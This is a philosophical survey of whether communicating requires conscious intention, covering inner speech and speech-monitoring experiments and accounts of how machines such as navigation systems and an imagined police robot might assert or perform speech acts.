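People do little consciously, but this is weak support for the view that machines could intend things, though people who hold that view sometimes cite it. Cases like the farmer's show only what can go unnoticed in someone who is otherwise conscious. The farmer didn't notice his intention, but he could have, so he meets Searle's condition. He also has a lifetime of experience from which his intention could derive its content. The roadside system has no experience and, we are supposing, can't have any, so none of its states could become conscious, however well it plans or reports on its plans.

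Carruthers's view complicates this comparison. If people learn their intentions only by interpreting themselves, and the intentions never become conscious, then the farmer fails Searle's condition too. Searle's defenders could relax the condition to require only that an agent be able to find out what it intends by interpreting itself. But a machine with a good record of its own behaviour might be able to do that.

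Replacing intentions with objectives doesn't help the case for machine communication either, because Searle's argument concerns content, not confidence. The woman who shouts "Weir!" wants the canoeist to learn about the weir, and this aim presents things under one aspect, just as an intention does. A mere goal, like the missile's, needn't represent anything, so the argument doesn't apply to it. But Grice's speaker aims to get someone to recognise something, and it's difficult to see how a system could have that aim without representing it.

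### Whether communication needs these intentions

Devitt, in *Three Mistakes About Semantic Intentions*, thinks Griceans require the wrong mental state for meaning something. He doubts that speakers have anything like Grice's nested intentions, one version of which has five clauses. Grice denied that speakers go through such complicated thoughts, but Devitt replies that without them Grice's theory has nothing with which to explain meaning. Devitt proposes that a speaker means something simply by expressing a thought. People can do this without addressing anyone, as when they write notes or try out lines of poetry, and some clever talkers do it hoping that their listener will miss the point.

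If this is right, a speaker can mean that the bridge is out without any aim concerning a hearer. But a man who mutters it to himself hasn't warned anybody. Devitt accepts that communicating a thought means expressing it with the intention of being understood, so his account lowers the requirements for meaning something but leaves those for warning someone about the same. The question about content also remains, because an agent can express a thought only if it has one, and the dependence claim applies to thoughts as much as to intentions. Devitt suggests that a bee's dance may get its meaning from some "lesser" representational state, but he doesn't say whether a bee must experience anything to be in that state.

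Like Ludwig, Devitt rejects every version of the success-belief requirement. He thinks a shipwrecked woman could rationally intend to swim to a shore she believes she can't reach, because she knows she might be wrong.

Harris, in *Intention Recognition as the Mechanism of Human Communication*, keeps the communicative intentions but gives them a different job. He thinks that testing definitions of meaning against counterexamples has failed, and wants to find out which parts of the human mind make communication possible. He names three capacities:

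- Planning. A speaker forms the intention to have some effect on a hearer, as a step towards something else that she wants.
- Mindreading. She predicts how the hearer will take her words, and he works out what she intends.
- Language. A partly separate system turns her plan into a sentence, and the hearer's system turns the sentence into incomplete evidence of her plan.

This gives Harris an answer to examples like Devitt's. Someone who rehearses a speech uses the same language system, but as part of a plan to pretend to address an audience. The system can also help people clarify their thoughts. It has to produce particular words even when the plan behind them is vague, and hearing or reading those words may give the speaker a more precise thought than she started with. Harris admits that this last suggestion is speculative.

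He also argues that the part of the language system that handles meaning is closed to introspection. Linguists have had to reconstruct its rules from the outside, and a person with false beliefs about those rules understands sentences as well as anyone else. The rules also involve concepts that most speakers don't have, such as that of an assignment function. By Searle's standard, much of this system isn't mental. But Harris locates communicative intentions in planning, which he doesn't claim is closed off in the same way. The farmer may therefore have access to his intention but not to the process that put it into words.

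Harris describes the three capacities without requiring them to be conscious. But he is asking how humans communicate, and an answer wouldn't show that every communicator has to work the same way. Loar had the same worry about building human psychology into an account of language, since creatures with quite different minds might use the same language. To compare the roadside system with a human speaker in Harris's terms, we would ask whether it plans its utterances and predicts how drivers will understand them. If it did neither, it would lack the human mechanism, but it might still be telling drivers about the bridge by some other means.

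## Experiments on imagery, inner speech and awareness in speakers, since 1983

On the most demanding view of conscious intention, a speaker must first put what he is about to do into words or pictures. Before shouting "Bridge is out!", the farmer would have to say to himself something like "I'll warn that driver", or imagine the car stopping. Psychologists use the term inner speech for silent speech in a natural language, often experienced as a voice in the head. If people mostly speak without inner speech or mental pictures, this view would rule out speech acts by ordinary people as well as by the roadside system.

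### A regress of silent sentences

The view that every speech act requires an intention framed in inner speech can be challenged without experiments, because it leads to an infinite regress. On this view, the farmer must tell himself "I'll warn him" before he shouts. That silent sentence seems to be a speech act too, perhaps a decision or a promise to himself. If it is, it requires an earlier intention, framed in another silent sentence, and so on without end, so the farmer could never shout. Gilbert Ryle made a similar argument in 1949 against the idea that doing anything intelligently means first thinking about how to do it.

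The regress works only if silent sentences are speech acts, and philosophers disagree about that. In *Making Sense of Self Talk*, Geurts (2017) thinks they often are. He argues that talking to oneself is a way of making commitments. It can't be a way of passing on information, because the speaker would already know it. For example, a small boy whose mother has told him not to touch the toaster later stops himself by repeating her words. Geurts also denies that a sincere speech act must come after the mental state it expresses. The boy might form the intention to leave the toaster alone by giving himself the order. Geurts says only that his theory allows this, but if it happens, the regress ends at the first silent sentence. The farmer could then presumably form his intention by shouting, without saying anything to himself beforehand.

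Deamer (2020), in *Why Do We Talk To Ourselves?*, doubts that silently saying "This meal is horrible" commits the speaker to anything. She thinks we often talk to ourselves to find out what we mean, because we typically don't know our communicative intentions before we speak. When a person does know exactly what he is going to say, according to Deamer, it is because he has already rehearsed it in silent speech that was itself unrehearsed.

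The regress would be hardest to avoid if inner speech had the full set of Grice's intentions behind it. Unnsteinsson (2022), in *The social epistemology of introspection*, comes close to this view. He once said "Cheese!" aloud to himself in a supermarket, intending to remind himself to buy some, and he argues that such remarks, spoken or silent, use the same mental mechanism as telling things to other people. But he allows that a person may make them out of habit or without conscious reflection. He has to allow something like this, because if each silent reminder needed another silent sentence to frame the intention behind it, nobody could silently remind himself of anything.

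Others deny that inner speech is speech. A mental image of a duck isn't a duck, and perhaps a silent "I'll warn him" is only an image of somebody saying so. Daniel Gregory once argued against this by comparing inner speech to an actor's ordinary conversation and imagined speech to the lines he says on stage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) reports that he has since given up the view that inner speech is real speech. He has also argued that most of it isn't action, since we don't try to produce it and can't give reasons for it. If inner speech is only imagined, the regress stops after one step. But this doesn't help the demanding view much, because an actor who says "I'll warn him" on stage doesn't intend to warn anybody, so something else would have to make the farmer's imagined sentence an intention of his own.

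In *Inner Speech, Speech Acts, and the Metaphysics of Language*, Munroe suggests that inner speech may be an exception to the rule that speech acts need intentions. People use inner speech to plan what they say aloud and to correct it as they speak. Munroe argues that they lack the same control over inner speech because there is no "inner-inner speech". He describes his argument as schematic, and it seems to assume that only more speech can control speech. People can control other actions, such as playing the piano, without an inner version of the same action.

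On all these views, people produce at least some sentences, silent or spoken, without first putting an intention into words. Anyone who accepts this for silent sentences needs a reason to deny it for spoken ones. One could reply that the intention is a mental picture, since imagining a car stopping isn't a speech act on any account and so starts no regress. Whether speakers always have such pictures is a question for psychologists.

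### Beepers

In a study published in 2008, Christopher Heavey and Russell Hurlburt gave 30 college students beepers that went off at random. At each beep, the students noted what they had been experiencing just before it, and an interviewer later went through the notes with them. Each student contributed ten moments. On average, inner speech occurred in about 26% of the moments and mental pictures in about 34%. Students differed widely, with inner speech ranging from 0% to 75% of a student's moments.

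In about 22% of the moments, the students reported thinking something definite with no awareness of words, images or any other symbols. Hurlburt and Heavey call this unsymbolized thinking. In one of Hurlburt's examples, a woman wonders whether a friend will turn up in his car or his pickup truck, but she has no words in mind and doesn't picture either vehicle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers suggest that this is inner speech cut short, in which the person begins a silent sentence and stops when she has only its content, before it acquires sounds.

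The study gives good reason to think that people are often conscious without talking to themselves or picturing anything. It is weaker evidence about speaking, because the beeper rarely went off just before someone spoke, and a silent "I'll warn him" takes less than a second, so the samples could have missed it.

### People with no inner voice or mental pictures

People who lack inner speech altogether but talk normally would be more telling evidence. In 2024, Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan proposed calling this lack of inner speech "anendophasia". They compared 46 adults who had reported little inner speech on a questionnaire with 47 who had reported a lot. The group with little inner speech was worse at remembering lists of words and at judging whether the names of two pictured things rhymed. The two groups were about equally good at switching between tasks, which psychologists had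 thought people did partly by giving themselves silent instructions.

Nedergaard and Lupyan's participants followed written instructions and reported on their own experience, so they could evidently communicate, though the study didn't examine conversation. A more direct test would compare how many uncorrected slips people with and without anendophasia make when they speak. Munroe says that without inner speech we would be limited in our ability to plan what we say and to correct it as we go. If so, people with anendophasia should make more of these slips.

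A low score on a questionnaire also doesn't prove that a person has no inner speech. Andreas Lind, whose speech experiment is described below, questioned in a 2025 commentary whether anyone really lacks an inner voice. Hurlburt has long complained about questionnaires because people who are sure that they talk to themselves all day often find, once they carry a beeper, that they don't.

The evidence on mental pictures is better. Around 1% of people say they have none, a condition that Adam Zeman and colleagues named aphantasia in 2015. Blake Ross, a co-creator of the Firefox browser, has aphantasia and wrote a long, funny essay about it without picturing his readers. Rish Hinwar and Anthony Lambert surveyed 128 people in 2021, including 34 with aphantasia, and most of the 34 also reported weak or absent auditory imagery. A person who tells a psychologist that they have neither kind of imagery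 is a counterexample to the demanding view, if the report is true.

Some physical evidence supports the reports of people with aphantasia, who say they see nothing when they try to imagine something. Most people's pupils shrink slightly when they imagine a bright shape, but in a 2022 study by Lachlan Kay and colleagues, the pupils of 18 people with aphantasia did not detectably do so. In a 2025 brain-scanning study, Shuai Chang and colleagues asked people with aphantasia to imagine patterns. They could tell which pattern a participant was trying to imagine from activity in the primary visual cortex, even though the participants reported seeing nothing. Perhaps, then, these people form images without experiencing them. That would not support the view that communicative acts require conscious intention, because an image nobody experiences would not make an intention conscious.

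### The gap between turns

The speed of conversation also leaves little time for silent preparation. Tanya Stivers and colleagues (2009) timed answers to yes-or-no questions in recordings of informal conversation in ten languages. The average gap between question and answer ranged from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 469 in Danish, and the most common gaps were between 0 and 200 milliseconds. Yet a person takes about 600 milliseconds to start naming a picture with a single word, and around a second and a half to start describing a simple scene.

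People plan their answer while the other person is still talking. Sara Bögels and colleagues (2015) asked quiz questions in two versions, one with the decisive clue early ("Which character, also called 007, appears in the famous movies?") and one with it at the end. Recordings of brain activity showed signs of planning within about half a second of the clue, even when the clue came early.

If the speaker also had to say "I'll tell her it's James Bond" to himself, he would have to plan that sentence and say it silently while listening to the rest of the question, and then plan the answer. People can sometimes do this, though they usually miss what the other person says, and it's hard to believe that they do it at every turn. The timing is less of a problem for a fleeting mental picture, but it doesn't show whether the planning itself is conscious.

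### Levelt's speaker and Dennett's

Willem Levelt's *Speaking* (1989) describes how the planning might work, using a model with three main stages. The conceptualizer selects what to convey and produces a "preverbal message", which isn't in English or any other natural language. The formulator finds words for the message, arranges them grammatically and specifies their sounds. The articulator then moves the mouth. For the farmer, the preverbal message would be roughly that this bridge is impassable, addressed to this driver as a warning, and the formulator would then turn it into the words "Bridge is out".

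In Levelt's model, speakers check for mistakes by listening to themselves. They hear what they say aloud, and they can also attend to the plan for the next few words just before saying them. Levelt calls this plan inner speech. Because inner speech is the formulator's output, an ordinary utterance can't start there. A speaker may say "I'll warn him" to himself first, but he would need a preverbal message to produce that sentence too.

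Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring*, quote Levelt's remark that "the mother of each speech act is a communicative intention". That sounds much like Grice, but Levelt added that his book was not concerned with where intentions come from. He thought that working out a message takes attention, whereas the later stages are mostly automatic. His model is therefore compatible with conscious intentions, as long as they don't have to be in words.

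In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Daniel Dennett objected that the conceptualizer is a little person in the head. If the message already specifies what to say to whom, and whether as a warning or a joke, how the speaker arrived at it remains unexplained. Dennett proposed that many small processes compete instead. Some supply words or phrases, others supply things worth saying, and the speaker's general frame of mind makes some of these more likely to win. No single process specifies the utterance in advance. The competition takes milliseconds, and people often learn exactly what they are saying as they say it.

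Frankfort, in *A new argument for 'Thinking-as-Speaking'*, reaches a similar conclusion about inner speech with a different argument. He argues that what a speaker means combines a force, such as deciding or asking, with a content that depends on the particular words. The speaker settles on the words only while producing the utterance, so no earlier mental state can fully represent what the speaker means. In a case like "I'll leave at 10.30", saying the words silently is the act of deciding.

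Grice's theory can still hold even if Dennett and Frankfort are right. The woman on the riverbank could have shouted "Look out!" instead of "Weir!", and there may have been no fact about which she would shout until she opened her mouth. Either way, she was trying to tell the canoeist about the danger. An intention can leave the wording open, just as someone can intend to go to the shop without having decided which side of the road to walk on. On a stronger version of Dennett's view, even the aim of telling the canoeist something forms only during the shout. That would rule out a complete script that the speaker reads through beforehand, but it would still be compatible with what Searle called an intention in action.

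Two studies from 2025 fit Levelt's order of events fairly well. Mingfang Zhang and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 35 volunteers as they typed sentences. Before each word was typed, the researchers could detect information about its context, then the word itself, then its syllables and finally its letters. Erin Kunz and colleagues recorded from the motor cortex of four people with severe paralysis and found that inner speech produced patterns much like those of attempted speech, but weaker. This is what one would expect if inner speech is speech that stops before it is said aloud, rather than the source of speech. Neither study shows how the overall message arises, which is what Levelt and Dennett disagree about.

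### Saying "grey" and hearing "green"

If a speaker has a clear idea beforehand of what he will say, he ought to notice when he hears himself say something else. Lind, Hall and colleagues tested this in *Speakers’ acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback* (2014). They recruited 83 people at Lund University in Sweden, mostly students, but lost the data of five to technical problems. The remaining 78 took a Stroop test, in which they saw colour names printed in various colours and had to say the colour of the print. They saw 250 words, one every couple of seconds, and heard their own voices through headphones that blocked most outside sound.

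Four times during the test, an experimenter in a hidden room swapped a word. The Swedish words for "grey" and "green" are *grå* and *grön*. When a participant saw the word "green" in grey print and correctly said *grå*, the system cut off his voice and played a recording of him saying *grön* from earlier in the test. On the other swap trials, it replaced *grön* with *grå*. After each swap, the screen showed the question "What did you say?" The same question appeared after four ordinary trials, where participants answered correctly 99.4% of the time. Afterwards, an interviewer asked increasingly pointed questions to find out whether they had noticed anything.

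After excluding failed swaps and trials on which the participant gave the wrong colour, Lind and colleagues had 284 swaps. They excluded 129 of these because the participant had already caught an earlier swap, which left 155. In 92 of the remaining swaps, the recording started within the few milliseconds they had set as ideal. Participants noticed 32% of these 92 swaps, and were certain only 4% of the time. When the timing was worse, they noticed about 55%.

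That left 91 swaps that nobody noticed. Participants reacted to them as follows:

| Reaction to an unnoticed swap | Trials |
|---|---|
| Reported having said the inserted word | 35 |
| Corrected themselves, for example "I mean grey" | 15 |
| Gave the right colour, but later explained that they had been correcting a mistake | 27 |
| Gave the right colour, with no clear sign of what they believed | 14 |

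In the 77 trials in the first three rows, people believed they had said a word they hadn't. That is 85% of the unnoticed swaps and about half of the 155 swaps that Lind and colleagues analysed. They conclude that people listen to themselves partly to find out what they have said, and that a speaker's intention may be less specific than Levelt assumed.

Sophie Meekings and colleagues at University College London argued in 2015 that hearing could hardly be the main way people know what they have said, since they calculated that participants had noticed about 73% of the swaps. They also pointed out that a voice in headphones isn't like the voice people hear when they speak, which reaches them largely through the bones of the skull. Perhaps any voice saying "green" would have confused people, and the experiment had no condition with a stranger's voice to rule this out. A Stroop test is also designed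 to make two words compete, and the effort of suppressing one may leave people less able to keep track of which they said.

The figure of 73% seems to come from dividing the 77 accepted words by all 284 swaps and counting the rest as noticed. This calculation includes 129 trials on which people were already alert to swaps and 14 on which it was unclear what they believed. Lind, Hall and colleagues (2015), in *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension*, replied that participants who have caught one swap start looking for others, which people don't do when listening to themselves in ordinary life. Counting only each person's first swap, people noticed 38%, even though half of those swaps were badly timed. This figure is the fairest because it leaves out everyone's later trials.

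They accepted that a stranger's voice might also work, since they think people use any plausible evidence of what they have said. In *Perceiving a Stranger's Voice as Being One's Own*, Zheng, MacDonald and colleagues (2011) played a stranger's voice to people as they talked, and they heard it as an altered version of their own as long as the words matched. But hearing one's own voice does make some difference. *I Hear My Voice; Therefore I Spoke* reports that 29 adults judged the interval between speaking and its outcome to be shorter when they heard their normal voice than when its pitch was distorted. Psychologists take a shorter judged interval as a sign of feeling responsible for the outcome.

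Lind and colleagues answered that the Stroop test should make swaps easier to catch than conversation would, because there is a right answer, the participant has just seen it, and he has got nearly all the others right. This is fair but doesn't fully meet the objection, because a task can provide a clear standard and still use up the attention people need to apply it. Only an experiment with ordinary talk could settle the matter, and swapping words there is hard because nobody can predict what people will say.

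The participants said the correct colour, so something in them had selected *grå* over *grön*, yet a second later many couldn't tell that it had. This is hard to explain if they had just consciously rehearsed the word, although a person might rehearse a word and then trust their ears over their memory. The experiment also provides little evidence about communicative intentions, since the participants were naming colours for a machine and weren't trying to get anyone to recognise anything.

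### Libet's clock

People who doubt that conscious intentions have any effect often cite an experiment by Benjamin Libet and colleagues (1983). Six students watched a spot circle a clock face and flexed a wrist or fingers whenever they felt like it. Afterwards they said where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. On average they placed the urge about 200 milliseconds before the movement, but the readiness potential, a slow change in the brain's electrical activity, began about 550 milliseconds before it. Many readers concluded that the brain had decided before the person was aware of deciding.

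Aaron Schurger and colleagues offered another explanation of the readiness potential in 2012. Brain activity constantly drifts up and down, and someone with no reason to move at one moment rather than another may move when it happens to cross a threshold. If researchers line up many recordings by the moment of movement and average them, they will see a gradual rise before it, even if nothing was decided until the threshold was reached. On this account, the start of the readiness potential isn't the start of a decision.

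At most, then, Libet's result suggests that a movement may be under way before the person notices an urge to make it, which fits the farmer's unnoticed intention to shout. It can't show that speech lacks conscious intentions. Libet's students had already agreed to flex their wrists and had no reason to do it at any particular moment, whereas the farmer shouts because a car is coming and chooses words that suit the danger. This difference may also affect brain activity. In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues had 18 people choose between charities, and found the usual readiness potential when the choice didn't affect the donations but hardly any when it did.

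### Speaking while asleep

All these experiments used people who were awake and conscious. The results are evidence against the claim that every speech act needs a silent sentence or a mental picture. But a speaker with neither may still have an unsymbolized conscious thought, or at least be aware of the listener.

Sleep talking is perhaps the closest people come to speaking without consciousness. Isabelle Arnulf and colleagues (2017) recorded 883 episodes of sleep talking from 232 people, nearly all of whom had sleep disorders. More than half of the utterances were mumbles, shouts or laughs. The rest contained over 3,000 intelligible words, most often "no". About a quarter of the episodes included a question. When sleepers seemed to be talking with someone, they left gaps of normal length for the replies.

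People can form questions and refusals while asleep, and can take conversational turns without a partner. Many sleep talkers are probably dreaming, so this doesn't show that they speak without experience. Someone who says "No!" to a figure in a dream may be fully conscious of refusing that figure, although the sleeper has refused nobody in the bedroom.

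## Speech acts without conscious intentions, the proposal of Green and Michel, 2013–2022

A navigation system can get a driver to turn left by saying "Turn left", though it presumably has even less conscious experience than a sleep talker. From 2013 onwards, several philosophers tried to describe what such machines do with words. Green and Michel went furthest in 2022, arguing that a machine could perform speech acts without any conscious intention.

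### Speech actants and quasi-assertions

In *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, Nickel (2013) uses the term "speech actant" for any original source of a linguistic message, human or not. A telephone isn't one, because it only passes on what others compose. A drive-through sign that greets each customer with the next number isn't one either, because it contributes too little to the message. But a program that gives directions is one, because it combines a map with the driver's position and the state of the traffic. Google Maps gave Nickel a route from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that included a roundabout at step 110. No engineer had composed those directions, and perhaps nobody had thought of them before.

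Nickel starts from a machine that Bernard Williams imagined in 1973, which makes observations, draws inferences and prints its conclusions. Williams denied that it really asserts anything, because it can't be insincere. Its internal state leads directly to the printout, so a false printout is a malfunction, not an attempt to deceive. Nickel replies that a machine's statements can be false by design, as when a coffee retailer pays engineers to make a navigation system misstate the fastest route so that drivers pass its shops. This answers only part of Williams's point, because the engineers chose the deception, and Williams required a machine that could itself decide whether to say what it believes.

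According to Nickel, a speech actant meets five conditions:

1. The content and force of the message are due to the actant, and to its own inferences and use of language.
2. It delivers the message actively.
3. It is usually sensitive to the standards for judging such a message, for example relevance.
4. If it presents something as true, it usually responds to the evidence, to its other related states and to the truth.
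5. Its message could be insincere, in the sense of departing by design from the norms of assertion.

Nickel thought that existing systems met these conditions to a substantial degree, but he saw a problem with illocutionary force. A program can produce a sentence in the form of a promise, but Grice explained what speakers mean in terms of their intentions, and Nickel accepted that simple programs have none. He suggested that a hearer can interpret the sentence by deliberately pretending that the program has intentions. This explains how the hearer understands the sentence, but not who, if anyone, has made a promise.

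Nickel answers that the machine speaks as a proxy. He compares it to eight-year-old Lisa, whose father Bart sends her to buy whole wheat flour. Lisa chooses the brand and deals with the shopkeeper, but anyone who wants to know the reason for the purchase should ask Bart. Similarly, a program composes the message, but the message's force comes from the person or company that deployed the program. Sometimes the law may have to decide whether a particular message has that force. For example, an airline whose ticketing program has missed a price rise might claim that the program's agreements don't bind the airline.

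The comparison with Lisa helps show who is responsible, but Lisa can intend the shopkeeper to understand her. Grice's followers want to know whether a machine needs anything like that ability.

Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, object that Nickel's condition about insincerity excludes too much. If an airport employee who announces a gate over the loudspeaker asserts something, they see no good reason to deny that a computer making the same announcement does too. The computer's announcement has the same function, sounds the same to passengers and gives them knowledge in the same way. They call a machine's sentence a quasi-assertion if the machine was designed to produce it in a way that people experience much like human testimony, and if the sentence conforms to a norm like the one for human testimony in that setting. "Quasi" marks the remaining differences,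 such as that machines make different kinds of mistakes from people and don't have the moral worth of a human speaker.

The roadside system's "The bridge is out" could easily be a quasi-assertion. But the airport argument concerns what passengers get from the announcement, and people can also get knowledge from a photograph. Grice distinguished that from being told something. Green and Michel add that if the argument worked, it would show that the computer simply asserts, and the notion of quasi-assertion would be unnecessary.

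Freiman and Miller answer the objection that a machine can't vouch for what it says by pointing out that people don't always do so either. In their example, a constable on patrol wants to know how his wife Betty is and asks a paperboy. The question reaches her through a woman hanging out her washing and then a neighbour, and "She's fine" comes back the same way. The go-betweens are responsible only for passing the message on accurately. This is a good reply about responsibility, but each go-between still intends the next person to understand. Freiman (2024) later proposed the concept of "AI-testimony", defined by a message's content, its production without direct human involvement and its resemblance to human testimony. He meant it to avoid crediting the machine with human-like agency.

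### From signals to objectives

Green and Michel wanted a definite answer to whether machines can perform speech acts, and gave two reasons the question matters. Conversations consist largely of speech acts, so a machine that could perform them would come closer to conversing in the full sense. Some speech acts also create moral relationships. If a machine could recognise a promise, people might be able to make promises to it and so take on obligations to it.

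Green and Michel begin with signals, which fall short of speech acts. A tree frog's bright skin signals that the frog is poisonous, because natural selection has shaped the skin to convey that information. A signal can be false, as when a mutant is born with the bright skin but no poison. We might then say, "Its colouring means that it is toxic, but it isn't." Grice used sentences of this form to pick out nonnatural meaning, such as that of the bell on a bus, but no frog intends anything by its skin, so signals don't fit neatly into either of his two kinds of meaning. Green had written elsewhere about "organic meaning", which he placed between natural signs and intentional communication. Witek (2021), in *The Origins of Meaning and the Nature of Speech Acts*, reports a reply by Mateusz Włodarczyk that Green's examples are only special cases of natural meaning.

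Verbal signalling extends this idea to sentences. If engineers design a system to convey the information in its sentences, the system verbally signals the information in each declarative sentence it produces. The roadside system therefore verbally signals that the bridge is out, whether or not it has any aims. Green and Michel offer this only as a sufficient condition, and it doesn't cover commands such as "Stop!"

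To get from signals to speech acts, they distinguish four kinds of mental state:

- Cognitive states include beliefs and memories.
- Conative states include desires, intentions and objectives.
- Affective states are emotions and moods.
- Experiential states, such as sensations and mental images, have a felt character.

Green and Michel see no reason why a thing that has one kind of state must have the others. A machine might have beliefs and objectives but no emotions or experiences, and if it could see, its vision would be like blindsight.

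Green and Michel hold that we may credit a machine with a belief only if it has a representation in the form of a statement, such as "The marble is in the bowl", and treats it as corresponding to how the world is. The machine must also be complex and perceptive enough to tell marbles from dice and kumquats, and able to infer that the marble is not in the cup. For an objective, the representation takes a form such as "Put the marble in the bowl", and the machine treats it as corresponding to how the world is to be changed. The machine must again be able to tell things apart and draw inferences. We are justified in ascribing these states if they are an indispensable part of a best explanation of what the machine does.

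A robot vacuum cleaner, like the heat-seeking missile, has only a goal, not an objective. For the roadside system to have the objective of stopping a driver, it would have to represent the driver's stopping as something to bring about. It would also have to distinguish drivers from deer and infer that a driver who has already turned round needs no message.

### The step from objectives to agents without consciousness

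Green and Michel accept Armstrong's proposal to replace intentions with objectives. His reason concerned confidence of success, and they add another, about consciousness. They say that some kinds of intention appear to be tied to consciousness. Pure intention seems to them to be a mixture of mental imagery, inner speech and impulses, which people typically experience consciously. The word "objective" doesn't suggest consciousness, so they think it opens up the possibility that something without consciousness could have the objectives that speech acts require.

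They cite Kieran Setiya's article *Intention* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009) for the term "pure intention", but the description of it as a mixture is their own. Setiya uses "pure intending" in Davidson's sense, with the example of intending to write a book review without having opened the book. He doesn't mention images, inner speech or impulses. When he discusses the view that people know what they are intentionally doing, he stresses that this knowledge needn't involve conscious belief.

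The description also seems mistaken. The reviewer still intends to write her review while she is asleep or doing her accounts, without picturing it, though she may have pictured it when she made the plan. Some philosophers even deny that pure intention exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, George Wilson holds that someone who intends to do something later is already doing something with that intention, even if only waiting. If he is right, Green and Michel lose their only example of an intention tied to consciousness.

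We would learn little about speech even from a correct account of pure intention, because pure intention is intention that a person hasn't started to act on, and a speaker is already acting. The farmer who shouts "Bridge is out!" in the middle of a phone call has only an intention in action. Davidson remarked that intention of exactly the same kind may be present both before an action and during it. If that is so, and pure intention consists of images and inner speech, then the farmer's intention does too. But his mind was on the price of feed, so it is more reasonable to conclude that neither kind of intention consists of images and inner speech.

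Green and Michel could have kept Grice's word, "intention". They count intentions as conative states and say that conative states needn't have any felt character. One of their examples is planning to learn Japanese before the age of 50, which is a pure intention for anyone who hasn't started. So by their account, something without experience could have intentions.

Replacing "intention" with "objective" does let Green and Michel avoid taking a stand on whether machines can have intentions. This may satisfy a reader who thinks that intending something requires a voice in the head, but it won't satisfy Searle, whose argument applies to objectives as much as to intentions. The important claim against him is that beliefs and aims can exist without experience. Green and Michel say they see no necessary connection between such states and experience, but they don't answer the arguments that there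 is one.

### Recorded, proxy and conditional speech acts

Having objectives is not enough to perform a speech act. Green and Michel's account of how a machine could perform one depends on three ways people's speech acts can extend beyond the moment of speaking.

The simplest case is recording. Someone who writes on a sheet of paper that Dodoma is the capital of Tanzania leaves a record of her assertion, and the paper itself doesn't assert anything.

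A proxy, by contrast, performs a speech act on someone else's behalf. In an example Green and Michel take from Ludwig's work on proxy assertion, a spokeswoman says, "The City Council approves the expenditure of funds for a new bus station." She isn't approving anything herself, and may have voted against the spending.

The third kind is conditional. Suppose a speaker asserts in October 2020 that if Biden wins, he will tackle the pandemic. When he wins, she becomes committed to the claim that he will tackle it, and she was mistaken if he doesn't, but it doesn't follow that she has asserted that claim. A state's tax law creates commitments in a similar way. If the rate is 6%, the state is committed to demanding $3,000 from a person who earned $50,000, but Green and Michel think it is only loosely true that the state is demanding the money. The commitment becomes an actual demand when a tax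 collector writes to that person.

Green and Michel imagine a letter from Missouri's revenue department. The taxpayer paid $1,234 but owed $1,432, so she must pay another $198, and she will owe 10% more if she misses the deadline. The clerk who wrote the letter presumably had some objective, but Green and Michel doubt that he needed a reflexive one, meaning an objective that he meant her to recognise. As long as he has the authority to speak for the state and keeps within its commitments, they think the letter contains records of assertions, a warning and a request. The taxpayer will feel that someone has informed and warned her. The clerk could also lie on the state's behalf by altering the figures.

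The clerk may have a reflexive objective after all. If he learned that the recipient had mistaken his letter for an advertisement, he would probably write again, which suggests that he wanted her to recognize what he meant. Grice never required a speaker to think about such an intention. A tax demand is also an official act, and Strawson had already allowed that in rule-governed procedures, following the form can sometimes be enough without the intention. So the letter is better evidence about official demands than about speech acts in general.

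### The fine system and the robot police officer

Green and Michel next replace the clerk with a machine. Traffic I is an imaginary municipal system connected to roadside cameras. It sends a driver a letter saying that he was travelling at 100 km/h where the limit is 80 and must pay a €50 fine, plus €10 if he is late. The letter includes a note that it was generated automatically and is valid without a signature.

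Traffic I verbally signals that the driver owes €50, but Green and Michel doubt that it also asserts this. They compare it to an automated supermarket till, which has the goal of receiving the right amount of cash but doesn't represent that goal. Traffic I has no objectives because it isn't sufficiently independent of its designers.

Their other machine, RobotCop, is a police robot that patrols the hard shoulder of a motorway. It measures speeds, follows the weather forecast and uses ten years of traffic statistics to predict accidents. One RobotCop reports a speeding driver to another, which stops him, checks his details and tells him what he has done. It can ask him why he was speeding. Depending on his answers, it may fine him €20 or let him off with a warning. It does this by deep learning, without consciously considering the alternatives.

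Green and Michel argue that RobotCop performs its tasks about as well as a human officer, and that since we rightly explain the officer's behaviour by beliefs and desires, we may explain RobotCop's in the same way. They think their argument requires only that RobotCop have objectives, which are less demanding than desires.

Green and Michel say that RobotCop meets the conditions for having beliefs, but they don't go through the corresponding conditions for objectives. Those conditions require a representation in the form of a statement or a command, and a deep-learning system needn't contain anything that looks like one. The discretion they describe also concerns the size of the fine, and a system could choose a fine very cleverly without aiming to make the driver understand it. To find out whether RobotCop has that aim, we would need to know what it does if the driver speaks no German or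 a passing lorry drowns out its voice. If it switches language or repeats itself, and stops once he has understood, that would be much better evidence.

### The numbered argument and its second premise

Green and Michel set out their argument roughly as follows:

1. Some machines verbally signal as proxies for a principal, and what they signal is within the scope of the principal's commitments.
2. When a machine does this, it performs a speech act by producing sentences with communicative objectives and without reflexive ones.
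3. So some machines perform speech acts by producing sentences with communicative objectives and without reflexive ones.

Green and Michel support the first premise with Traffic I and the second with RobotCop. They use "some machines" to mean technologically possible machines. In 2022, they knew of no one who had built a machine that fit the conclusion.

The argument is valid, but Traffic I is a counterexample to the second premise. As the municipality's proxy, it verbally signals that the driver owes €50, and the municipality is committed to fining drivers who go that fast. The second premise therefore implies that Traffic I performs a speech act and has communicative objectives. But Green and Michel had just denied that it has any objectives, and for that reason doubted that it asserts anything.

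Green and Michel could reply that Traffic I is only a device for delivering the municipality's words, not a proxy. They agree with Nickel that a proxy is normally expected to be sophisticated enough to represent what its principal wants. But if Traffic I isn't a proxy, it can't support the first premise. In answering an objection, they also say that a principal can appoint a proxy that meets no cognitive conditions.

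A better repair is to add objectives to both premises:

1. Some technologically possible machines verbally signal as proxies, within the scope of their principal's commitments and with communicative objectives of their own.
2. Any machine that does all this performs a speech act, even if it has no reflexive objective.
3. So some technologically possible machines perform speech acts.

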